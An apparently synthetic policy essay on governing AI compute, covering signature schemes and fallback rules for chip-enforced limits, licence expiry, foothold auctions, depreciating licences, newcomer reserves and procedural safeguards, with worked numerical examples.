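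If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its data centres. Chips could report which version they run, but a government might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two approvers could join to threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some might welcome this power, since a group could use it to demand a fairer distribution of benefits or stricter safety rules.

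Another option is a ratchet, which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. Holders could invest with more confidence because they would not have to fear new demands. But the authority could not tighten the rules if a kind of computation turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had banned most large workloads after a serious incident and then permitted them again one by one. In most other situations, it would lock in early mistakes.

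### A permanent fallback

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting every chip return to a permanently approved minimal set of rules, to limit the power of whoever signs the updates. These rules might, for example, only cap the size of a cluster. Aarne and Petrie compare such a baseline to a bill of rights because it would guarantee that some computation always remained possible.

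Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 1,000 H100s. After its update expired, the owner of 29,000 could still serve customers from 29 separate clusters, but the 100-day training run would take about eight years on one of them. The owner would lose its largest projects but keep much of its ordinary business, and a government might be more willing to impose that than to halt everything. Countries might also accept majority votes more easily if a vote could never cut them below the baseline.

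Aarne and Petrie see two obstacles. The fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware, and major states would probably refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

Another problem is that the fallback would itself be locked in. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If methods became 100 times as efficient over five years, a year on the same cluster would achieve as much as 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP does today. That exceeds the highest cap on a training run in the main proposals, and nobody could withdraw the permission. A size limit that shrank on a preset schedule would reduce the danger but give owners a weaker guarantee.

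### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date reduces lock-in only if holders don't expect automatic renewal. American spectrum licences had end dates, but the expectation of renewal gave incumbents almost as much security as permanent ownership. But if renewal is uncertain, holders have little reason to maintain or improve their equipment in the last years of a licence.

Rules need more frequent review than shares of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds, lists of controlled hardware and methods of detection at least once a year. The review should be able to tighten a rule or relax it, for instance relaxing it when anyone can buy a controlled item on the open market. They cite an American programme that requires the responsible agency to review its list of dangerous pathogens and toxins at least every two years. Shares of compute could run for longer,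 perhaps the useful life of a generation of chips. Investors would then know how much compute they could use, though not every rule that would apply to it.

### Auctions that compensate the old holder

Periodic auctions would let newcomers bid for an incumbent's licence. To protect investment, Milgrom and colleagues propose "foothold" auctions, in which the incumbent keeps a stake that shrinks each year. If the stake loses 10% a year and auctions take place every three years, an incumbent that is outbid receives about 70% of the price, and one that wins pays about 30%.

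In the data-centre example, the owner has earned $90 million by the first auction. Suppose the right to run the site for the last two years sells for $60 million. If the owner loses, it receives $42 million. If it wins, it pays $18 million and earns another $60 million. Ignoring what it paid for the licence at the start, it ends up with $132 million either way, which is enough to justify spending $100 million to build the site.

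Milgrom and colleagues prefer a "depreciating licence", which has no end date. The holder states a price at which anybody may buy the licence, and pays a yearly fee of perhaps 10 to 20% of that price. At 10%, a company that states $100 million pays $10 million a year. Stating $200 million to keep competitors away would double the fee, while stating only $50 million to save on fees may mean losing the licence for that sum. This makes hoarding expensive and lets a company with a new use for the licence buy it at any time without the government's help. Milgrom and colleagues concede that foothold auctions, which need fewer changes to existing practice, would move licences more slowly without encouraging more investment.

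For compute, the permanent offer to sell could let the largest AI company buy out a promising competitor whenever it could afford the stated price. A start-up with little cash could not pay the fee on a price high enough to prevent this. A purchase might also interrupt a training run. The authority would need to vet buyers, which would bring back the approvals and delays that the scheme is meant to avoid. Neither design has been tried on compute, but foothold auctions look safer because the authority can vet all bidders beforehand and holders know when a sale may happen.

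### Reserves for newcomers

An authority could set some compute aside for universities, small companies or countries that join late, but it would have to replenish this reserve regularly. If State A and State B each held 40 units and had to return 10% of them every year, the reserve would gain 8 units in the first year. Governments might accept this requirement at the start, before anyone has built anything that relies on the units, but it would be much harder to introduce later.

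The authority must also decide whether newcomers may sell the compute they receive. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings of universal basic capital, because the reduction in inequality would otherwise collapse. By the same reasoning, reserved compute that newcomers could sell would tend to end up with the richest companies. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would leave chips idle whenever a university needed fewer than it had.

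The FCC's plan for the same band could be a model for using idle capacity. Military users come first and licence holders second, and anyone else may use the band free of charge as long as they give way when it is busy. A compute provider could likewise let newcomers use idle chips as long as they stop when the main holder returns. This would suit short jobs and experiments, but a long training run would have to save its progress often and might never finish.

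Milgrom and colleagues also propose that the government raise the minimum price as it sells more of the licences in an area, because each sale leaves less room for free users. A compute authority with 100 units could do the same, setting a low minimum price for the first 70 and raising it for each further block. Any units unsold at the higher prices would stay in the reserve.

### Automatic adjustment

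A formula can change allocations without a new political fight each time. Bornstein and Bedi cite the European emissions system, which changes a company's free allowance once its two-year average output has moved more than 15% from the level used to set the old allowance.

This works tolerably for steel, but it would lag far behind a young AI company's needs. Suppose a start-up uses 10 units of compute in one year and 30 in the next, and needs 90 in the third. Its allowance would be its two-year average of 20 units, which covers 22% of its needs. An incumbent that grows from 100 to 105 units averages 102.5, which is too small a change to trigger an adjustment. It keeps its old allowance of 100 and needs about 110, so 91% of its needs are covered. The formula therefore favours the incumbent even though it adjusts automatically. A shorter average would help the start-up, but it would also reward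 companies sooner for using more compute.

### Safeguards that slow change

Sastry and colleagues want legal limits on the controls an authority may impose, along with public consultation, internal inspectors, advisory boards and court review. These safeguards would make it harder to punish a political opponent or favour a friendly company, but also harder to correct an honest mistake. A large company can also afford a long court case better than the start-up that wants its chips.

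An authority could therefore treat stopping a chip and giving it to someone else as separate decisions. It could suspend a dangerous use immediately for a short, fixed time, but complete the full procedure before permanently reassigning the compute. A wrongful two-week suspension of 10,000 chips would cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip per hour, which the authority could repay.
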